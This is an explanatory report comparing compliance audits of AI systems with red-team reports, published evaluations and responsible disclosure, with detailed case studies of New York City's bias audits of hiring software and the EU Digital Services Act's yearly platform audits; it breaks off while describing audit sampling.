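# How compliance audits of AI systems differ from red-team reports, published evaluations and responsible disclosure

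## The kinds of safety assessment and how to compare them

A safety assessment of an AI system is any organised activity that measures the system or its developer, or checks a claim about either. Companies, governments, research institutes and individuals carry out these assessments. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, customers to decide whether to buy it, and regulators to decide whether someone has broken a rule. This report compares four kinds: compliance audits, developers' red-team reports, published evaluations and responsible disclosure. They developed in different fields and still follow those fields' differing standards for what counts as proof.

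The compliance audit comes from accounting. Once a year, an outside accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules and signs an opinion, which a bank can rely on when it lends the company money. In a compliance audit of AI, a qualified party examines whether an organisation or system meets a stated requirement and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on.

In AI red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse. The practice began in the armed forces, where one group of officers played the enemy, or "red" side, against their own army's plans, and computer security firms later adopted it. A developer's red-team report is the company's own published account of such tests. It usually forms part of a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its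 tests, risks and safeguards.

A published evaluation, like a scientific measurement, reports both the result and the method so that others can check it. A consumer magazine does this when it washes identically stained shirts in twenty machines and prints its procedure beside the scores. Similarly, an institute gives a model a fixed series of hacking exercises, then publishes the method and the share of exercises the model solved.

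Responsible disclosure, now often called coordinated disclosure, comes from software security. Suppose a customer notices that her bank's website shows her other people's statements. She tells the bank privately, gives it an agreed time to fix the flaw, and only then makes it public. A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can follow the same steps with the developer.

### What people mean by "audit"

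The names for these activities are less settled than the activities themselves. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people sometimes use auditing, impact assessment, red teaming, evaluation and assurance as synonyms and sometimes use them to mean quite distinct things. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker wished that auditing always meant independent verification of a specific set of facts, but admitted that it does not. A buyer who reads that a product was audited therefore cannot tell whether the auditor inspected the company's procedures, put test questions to the model, or did both.

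*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Assessment covers both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. For example, measuring how often a model writes working malware is evaluation, while checking the developer's statement that the rate is 4 per cent is verification. An auditor may do either, but as part of a systematic examination and for someone who will rely on the answer.

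Other researchers define audits differently. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, understand audits as formalised evaluation processes of AI models. These audits are usually based on a specific procedure, such as a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise, and need not involve a law or promise. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, that aims to find what is wrong. They use "assurance" for a broader and more constructive exercise that also looks at how people designed and built the system. They borrow the contrast from business accounting, although accountants also use "assurance" as the general term and "audit" for one grade of it.

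California has written another meaning of "audit" into law. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that someone has implemented for an AI system and that are necessary for compliance with state law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), governs who may sell these audits. An earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments of whether the model itself complies with state law, and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The narrower definition matters because a company can have every control the law requires and still release a model that behaves badly.

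Two simple jobs show how far apart these meanings lie.

| Whose usage | Someone puts a fixed set of test questions to a model | Someone checks how a developer handles incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | An evaluation; part of an audit if it serves to test a claim or a standard | An audit, if a qualified party does it systematically against a standard |
| Staufer and colleagues | An audit, if the process is formal | Outside the definition, which concerns models |
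| Kim and colleagues | An audit, if the tester works from set criteria | Part of assurance |
| California's SB 813 | Usually outside the definition | An audit, if state law requires the procedure |

As defined at the start, a compliance audit is an examination by a qualified party of whether an organisation or system meets a stated requirement, with a conclusion that others can rely on. This is close to the definition by Brundage and colleagues, but it does not include the deep access to non-public information that they advocate for frontier AI audits, because an auditor's level of access should be checked in each case rather than assumed. A benchmark run on its own, however careful, counts as an evaluation rather than a compliance audit.

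### The parts of an audit

The accounting profession's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* lists five elements of an assurance engagement, such as an audit: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and an assurance report. For AI, the convenient terms are the subject, the criterion, the evidence, the auditor's independence and the conclusion. For example, a developer might have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In that policy, the developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. An auditor then checks whether the developer kept that promise last year.

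The assessment covers the company's testing and release practice over the year. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, and the firm EY sort AI assessments into three categories by what the assessor examines. Governance assessments cover a company's policies, processes and personnel. Conformity assessments cover whether a system complies with laws or standards, and performance assessments cover how well it does its job, for instance how accurate it is. A reader who mistakes one subject for another will take a good result as reassurance about something the assessor didn't examine.

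The criterion is the law, standard or written promise that the auditor judges against. In the example, it is the sentence in the safety framework. An audit can be no better than its criterion. An auditor can check a promise like "We test every model before release", but not one like "We take biological risk seriously". Brundage and colleagues concede that verifying trivial claims has limited value, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own words. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that independent evaluations styled as audits will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. One commenter told the agency that audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question, since auditors could face liability for false assurance. Without agreed standards, the answer may instead have to weigh many factors,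 and readers then need to know the auditor's scope and method to interpret it.

Evidence in the example would include test logs, release dates, internal messages and interviews with staff. The accounting standard requires "sufficient appropriate evidence", according to the definition reproduced in IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*. "Sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence, and "appropriate" to its relevance and reliability. A manager's word that the tests took place is weak evidence. Time-stamped logs are stronger, especially if the auditor personally extracted them from the system rather than receiving them by e-mail.

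Independence concerns the relationship between three parties: the company that answers for the subject, the auditor who examines it, and whoever uses the conclusion. If the company examines itself, the user has only the company's word. Bogen describes a scale of independence. At the low end is self-assessment, which benefits from privileged access. In the middle is verification by a credible actor who is reasonably disinterested in the result, and at the high end are impartial efforts with no constraint on what assessors may ask or how they may describe the findings. An auditor who is paid by the client and accepts the client's scope belongs somewhere in the middle. More independent assessors often have less access. NTIA notes that insiders can reach the relevant material but may be more forgiving when evaluating themselves than outsiders would be.

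The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the accounting profession's international rules, recognises two grades of conclusion, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher grade and needs more evidence. The auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that the developer tested every model before release, in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to light to suggest that the developer failed to test. In ordinary financial reporting, accountants call only the higher grade an audit and call the lower one a review, but writers on AI seldom observe this distinction. Brundage and colleagues also use "reasonable assurance" for the higher degree of confidence, though as part of a longer scale of their own.

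Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the auditor's more limited job. Some engagements that look like audits offer no assurance at all. ACCA and EY point out that some AI assessments end in an explicit opinion, while others only summarise the procedures the assessor performed and leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

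### Purpose, evidence and reproducibility

The same three questions can go to any assessment. What is it for? What evidence must it meet? Who could reproduce it?

The first thing to compare is purpose, because a method that suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another. Bogen groups the goals of assessment into four: to inform people about a system's characteristics and risks, to evaluate whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, to communicate this to the people it concerns, and to change how companies behave. Companies use the term "red teaming," for example, for exercises that have different purposes and need different methods. A company that wants to discover unforeseen harms needs many different testers who are free to use the system as they like in realistic situations, while one that wants to know whether a particular safeguard works may do better with a few specialists,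 a precise definition of failure and a fixed protocol. Developers also have their own purposes for inviting outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, expects third-party assessments to help confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement in-house expertise.

The evidence standard is what an assessor needs before drawing a conclusion, and it differs considerably between the four kinds of assessment. An auditor needs enough evidence to judge whether the criterion is met, at the chosen grade of assurance. A red-teamer needs only one success to prove that a failure is possible, but cannot prove it impossible even with a thousand unsuccessful attempts, since the next tester may be more skilled or patient. An evaluator who publishes a rate needs enough trials to make the figure stable, as well as serious elicitation, which is the effort to bring out what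 a model can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A finder who reports a flaw needs a demonstration that the developer's engineers can follow.

Missing evidence is harder to handle. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes the dilemma in a post on the forum LessWrong. If an assessor makes a best guess about whatever a developer keeps secret, a developer that performs surprisingly badly is better off keeping quiet. If the assessor lowers marks for secrecy, readers can't take its marks at face value. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies, initially gave Google a poor mark on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then called the ratings less credible. Unlike a scoreboard, an auditor can qualify the conclusion, or decline to give one, and state what it could not see. The profession's main standard for such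 work, IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022), includes guidance on these "modified" conclusions.

Reproducibility means whether someone else, following the report, would reach the same result, such as an institute's finding that a model solved 30 of 100 hacking exercises. However, people use the word for at least three different things.

- The same team repeats the test. The institute runs its 100 exercises again and sees whether the model still solves about 30. Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so a single run can mislead.
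- Another team repeats the test with the same materials. It needs the exercises, the prompts, the same version of the model and the same harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during the test. Agreement suggests that the institute made no slip in carrying out the work or counting the results.
- Another team reaches the finding with its own materials. It writes new exercises of similar difficulty, builds its own harness and again finds that the model solves about a third. Agreement now suggests that the finding is about the model and not about the quirks of one test.

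Researchers often call these repeatability, reproducibility and replicability, though some fields swap the last two names. An assessment can do well in one sense and badly in another. For example, an institute that keeps its exercises secret, so that developers cannot train on them, can repeat its own test, but outsiders cannot. They may still be able to check the finding with their own exercises if the developer still offers the same model, though developers often don't do so for long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the models and the software around them.

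Audits are hard for the public to reproduce, and to some extent this is unavoidable. The auditor in the example read internal messages, security records and perhaps the minutes of board meetings. Brundage and colleagues argue that many such details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret, and they note that developers already withhold some of them because criminals could use them to break safeguards. The audit also examined a series of decisions the company made last year, which cannot be repeated.

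The profession instead asks auditors to document their work so that a regulator, a court or a replacement auditor can retrace it. The usual test in accounting is whether an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the job could understand from the file what the first auditor did, what evidence came in, and how the conclusion followed. NTIA wants something similar from companies, which should keep enough documentation throughout a system's life for an evaluator to answer the audit's questions. The measure of success is what Brundage and colleagues call inter-rater reliability, the extent to which two auditors agree when they examine the same evidence. This amounts to reproduction by another team with the same materials, except that only people with permission to open the file can take part. Brundage and colleagues would also make audit procedures automated, transparent and reproducible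 wherever feasible, mainly so that auditors treat different companies alike. Ordinary readers still depend on someone else being able and willing to check the work.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Shlegeris makes a distinction that cuts across the four kinds, between assessors who generate facts and assessors who analyse evidence. The first group runs tests to learn something nobody knew. The second group works out what facts, mostly from someone else and often from the developer, imply about risk. His examples of fact generation include the dangerous-capability tests run by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and by the UK's AI Security Institute. Security testers who try to break into a company's network also generate facts. METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage was evidence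 analysis, and so is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades developers.

He complains that widely cited papers on AI auditing and evaluation, such as *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't distinguish establishing individual facts from weighing the whole case. He thinks the two plausibly require very different skills. He also suspects that, when AI is most dangerous, outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts that bear on the risk, with developers reporting the rest. Someone who weighs the whole case would then work several steps away from someone who establishes a single fact. He sees little gain in having the people who attack a company's network work in the same organisation as the people who write the company's overall assessment.

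Outsiders can check a generated fact by rerunning the test, if they have the materials, but they can check an analysis only by reading the evidence and following the argument. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as a criticism, for basing a report's conclusion on facts left out of the report. Readers who are told "The model solved 30 exercises" must take that fact on trust, but they know what it is. If they are told only "On the basis of private information, things look fine", they have no evidence to examine. The missing facts may be the company's secrets, such as the contents of its security logs, or the assessor's, such as unpublished test questions. An audit of confidential records launders evidence almost by design, and this is a large part of its usefulness to people who would never see those records.

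There is still a good case for having the same people generate the facts and analyse them. An analyst who works only from what the company provides cannot easily tell a sound test from a weak one, and cannot see tests that the company ran but left out. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors to be able to choose their own measures rather than only validate those the company preselected, and to verify more claims directly where the stakes justify it, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error. Conversely, a team that only generates facts may test one model thoroughly and treat the result as a verdict on the whole company, whose risks also depend on its security and on who can overrule whom before a release. Brundage and colleagues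 call this an abstraction error. Kim and colleagues similarly regard processes and outcomes as complementary signals of a system's quality, each incomplete on its own.

The objection about skills is easier to answer than the objection about concepts. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor can hire specialists for particular tests, or several organisations can audit together, so that no one group has to be good at everything. Neither approach helps a reader who cannot tell which statements in the final report the auditors established themselves and which they accepted from the company. Shlegeris seems right that one organisation may well do both jobs, but that its report should mark which is which.

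## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how applicants of each sex and race fare when the software assesses them. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. In Shlegeris's terms, an auditor under this law generates facts but does almost no analysis, because the work is mostly counting and dividing and the law sets no figure that the software must reach.

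### Tools, employers and auditors

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs tied to an office there. Most employers lease the software from vendors. The law places no duties on these vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction.

The statute, as quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive, defines an automated employment decision tool as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. The definition also requires that the employer use this output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explained this phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software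 qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

A bank needs an audit if it ranks CVs by software and interviews the top twenty applicants without looking at anything else. Another bank could lease the same software without needing an audit if its recruiters read every CV and gave the ranking no more weight than work experience. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, describes this as a loophole that keeps an employer outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. Applicants can't see how much weight a bank gives the ranking, so they can't tell whether the law covers that bank.

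The auditor may be any person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. Anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool is disqualified, as is anyone who has a job with, or a financial interest in, the employer or vendor during the audit. The rule does not require auditors to have any training or licence. One commenter on the draft asked the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to set professional standards for auditors and to look at factors beyond impact ratios, but the final rule does neither. The vendor may supply the data, as it does in one of the rule's examples.

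Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race wasn't recorded. The employer must also notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation if other laws provide one, but Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to a human reviewer. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so an employer can't easily estimate the penalty for ignoring it.

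### The impact ratio

For software that selects applicants or sorts them into groups, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 120 men. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.50, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The men have the highest selection rate, so their ratio is 1.00. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex. A full audit of one tool can therefore contain 23 ratios.

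Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.80, and with one fewer woman selected it would be 0.78. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish the table and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might well be breaching federal law.

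Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. If 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67.

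The median is convenient because an auditor can calculate it without knowing how the employer uses the scores, but this also means it can mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00, but the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, nine of whom are men. At the interview cut-off, the women's ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.09, or 0.11.

Small groups are also a problem, because a single applicant can change their ratio substantially. In the rule's sample audit of a CV-screening tool, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they give a reason and still publish the group's numbers. This avoids alarming readers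 over one applicant, but often leaves the smallest minorities without a ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20 per cent of ratios on this ground, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

### Borrowed and invented applicants

An audit on an employer's website may be based largely or entirely on other employers' applicants. The rule calls for historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, but these records may come from several employers. An employer may rely on other employers' records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If a bank adds 200 applicants to a pool of 50,000 from retail chains, the ratios on the bank's website almost entirely reflect the retail chains' applicants.

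The auditor may use test data, meaning any data other than historical data, if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule does not define that phrase. The summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every bias audit the researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the reports, 75 per cent used historical data, 16 per cent used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type in the other 9 per cent. One auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores do not depend on sex or race, so with enough of them the ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves.

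Even with good data, much depends on the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues tested how much of this information a job seeker could find. They recruited 155 students at Cornell University, trained them for an hour and gave them up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results mainly concern professional jobs. The students searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The researchers then checked the students'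 findings, and the organisation Consumer Reports e-mailed the employers to ask whether the team had missed anything.

In the final count, 18 employers had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices.

The researchers do not call these numbers mass disobedience, because an employer may have no public report for several reasons. It may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its use, as the second bank above could. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students did not look. An employer with no posted notice may have sent it by e-mail, which the rule allows. Some of these employers are breaking the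 law and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count employers that had visibly complied, but could not calculate a rate of compliance, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the e-mails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a legal reason not to post poor results, since a posted ratio below 0.80 can be used as evidence in a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.80. In a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that ratio, and several said they had clients who paid for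 an audit and then declined to post it. These are interview accounts rather than measurements, but they fit the pattern that selective posting would produce.

In the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53 per cent of the audits contain at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an audit with 23 ratios, many of them for small groups, is included in the 53 per cent if just one ratio is low, even if nearly all the others are high.

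### The Comptroller's audit of the city

If outsiders can't tell who is breaking the law, the city has to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the department enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm DLA Piper. The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

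Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The gap between one and 17 matters because reviewers applying a rule based on arithmetic ought to agree. They disagreed here partly because the disputed points went beyond the arithmetic and partly because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are potential violations that nobody had fully investigated.

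The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which included them because they had posted audits. The department had therefore examined employers that had at least tried to comply. To find the others, it relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned test complaints in to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

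The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had restricted it to acting on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, review bias audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It would not commit to creating a process for finding violators without a complaint, researching why so few people complain, or fully investigating the 17 potential violations. It therefore still has little means of detecting employers that post no audits.

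The department has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City*, a law firm alert from November 2026, describes a larger budget, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools, though most of the initiatives in the alert concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

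### How much the arithmetic can settle

A great advantage of the impact ratio is that anyone can recompute it from a posted summary, without expert judgement or access to the software. If 40 of 100 applicants in one group were selected, and 60 of 120 in the most selected group, the ratio is 40 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates in the published tables that did not match the numbers of applicants beside them. In 54 per cent of the audits they also found at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's formula because it divides each group's rate by the highest rate. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Few other kinds of AI audit would let outsiders catch such mistakes from the published report alone.

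Members of the public can recompute the ratio, but they can't check the numbers that went into it, such as whether the tool really selected 40 women, because only the employer, the vendor and the auditor have the applicants' records. Those records are also often incomplete. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered everyone else.

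Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants of unknown group could change the published ratios. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants of unknown group all belong to that group too, its true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex and all were women, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, if the tool rejected them all, and 90 ÷ 150, or 0.60, if it selected them all. Against the men's rate of 0.50, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. Across the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.80 under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known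 ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

A correct ratio also does not show whether the tool selects people who can do the work. Software that picked applicants at random, regardless of ability, would score close to 1.00 in a large sample. The rule does not require the auditor to examine whether high scorers become better employees.

The ratio does not determine whether the tool is lawful either. A New York bias audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Federal law also prohibits discrimination based on age, disability and religion, among other things, and it applies equally to automated and human decisions, as The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains. In 2023 an employer settled with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission over software that automatically rejected older applicants. If that software had rejected older men and women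 of every race at equal rates, its impact ratios would have been perfect. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because the commission treats the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb and an employer can defend a practice that the job requires.

The law requires auditors to provide only the figures, not a verdict on the tool, reasonable assurance or an opinion of the kind that auditors of large online platforms give in the European Union. Some published claims go well beyond this. Gerchick and colleagues cite a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", and an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" although most applicants' demographic data was missing.

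Defenders of the law can argue that a narrow rule is a workable start. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe it as a minimum set of tests and offer their criticisms to help other cities and states write better versions. They work for Eticas, which built software for these audits, but their point does not depend on that. If the law had required auditors to certify a tool as fair, employers, vendors and civil rights groups would first have had to accept a definition of fairness, and it might never have passed. Because it required a few specified numbers instead, auditors could begin at once, and researchers could find errors and propose fixes. Gerchick and colleagues suggest several inexpensive fixes, including a public register of audits, a standard machine-readable format and a ban on overwriting old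 reports.

This is a good defence of the simple calculation, but a weaker one of letting employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city could keep the calculation and still require every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool. Readers could then learn something from the absence of an audit on an employer's website. Connecticut's new law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, derives from laws such as New York's, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but it requires employers to notify applicants and leaves out the bias audit.

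## The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on how online services deal with illegal content, advertising, recommendations and wider risks to the public. It is separate from the EU's AI Act and that law's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must give an opinion on whether the company obeyed the law, whereas New York's bias auditors only have to calculate ratios. Many of the DSA's duties are loosely worded, so the auditor first has to decide what they require.

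### Who audits whom, and what they publish

The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the services that need an audit. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The first 19 included YouTube, TikTok, Amazon, Wikipedia, and the search engines Google and Bing. By the end of August 2026 the Commission had designated 28, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

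Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Under Article 37, the auditor must have no conflict of interest and must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may do the job for more than ten years in a row. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules. For example, a firm that advised a platform on its content moderation cannot audit that platform, but the firm that audits its annual accounts can. Several firms may share an audit if none of them has all the necessary skills.

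The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the profession's two levels, and give a separate conclusion on every duty. A conclusion is "positive" if the company complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks, and "negative" if it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance either way, the report must explain why.

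According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the company must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion. It may remove confidential information first. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company must also publish an implementation report that explains how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

### Algorithms and chatbots

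Several of the audited duties concern algorithms. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer a version of them that doesn't rely on profiling, which means analysing a user's personal data to predict interests or behaviour. Platforms may not target advertisements using sensitive data such as health or religion, or show minors advertisements based on profiling. The largest services must assess and reduce "systemic risks" arising from their design, such as harm to elections or to children. The audit rules also cover generative models, and mention chat functions built on large language models.

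On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it is the first AI chatbot on the list and that, by OpenAI's own figure, ChatGPT search has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it both answers prompts and searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search function will now be subject to audits. It is less clear how an auditor should treat a conversation in which ChatGPT answers without searching.

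The public may not see the first audit report until about the end of March 2028. The audited period starts around the end of 2026, four months after the company receives notice. The auditor then has up to a year to complete the report, and publication is allowed another three months.

### From a duty to an opinion

Platforms may not show a user advertisements based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. An auditor might, for example, check compliance with this rule at a video platform with two million teenage accounts.

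The auditor must first decide what "reasonable certainty" means. If it means the age a user typed in at sign-up, a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 gets no protection. If the platform also estimates ages from viewing habits, the auditor could hold it to those estimates, which might protect that child. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firm EY used the stated age as the test for Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, Meta, shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors. For YouTube, EY reported checking the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure.

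Next, the auditor needs a benchmark, a standard definite enough to test against. The platform provides the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Here the benchmark might be that the advertising system ignores personal profiles for every account marked as under 18. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the level of error that would change the conclusion. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reports a tolerated error of 5 per cent in EY's audit of Snapchat. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers too lenient, under the rules the auditor should add a comment rather than fail the platform.

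The auditor then inspects the system's design and records. This could mean reading the code that switches off profiling, reviewing the year's log of changes and interviewing the engineers. Under ISAE 3000, the assurance standard used in the first DSA audits, the auditor can also repeat a procedure independently, for instance by requesting advertisements for a test account. The Commission's rules require tests of the algorithm itself only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary.

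The auditor then draws a sample of advertisements shown to teenage accounts and checks in the logs how the system chose each one. Under EY's published method, 25 items are enough for any population above 250. If one of the 25 breaks the benchmark (an exception), EY tests at least 15 more, for at least 40 in total.

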